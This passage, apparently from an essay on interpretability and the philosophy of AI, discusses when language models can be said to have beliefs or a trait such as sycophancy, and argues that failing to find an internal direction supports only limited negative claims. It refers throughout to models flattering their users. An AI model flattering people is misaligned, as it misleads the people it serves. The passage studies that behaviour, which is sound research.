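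Herrmann and Levinstein think that if language models had no representations that met their conditions for belief, it would probably not be very useful to describe the models as having beliefs. A similar rule for traits would be too strict, because "sycophantic" can usefully describe a model whose flattery is predictable but has several causes.

A researcher who fails to find a direction should limit any negative claim about internal states to the method, examples, layers and tokens she tried. To conclude that the model has no trait of sycophancy, even on the pattern view, she would need behavioural evidence, such as a finding that its flattery is rare in ordinary conversations or follows no repeatable pattern.
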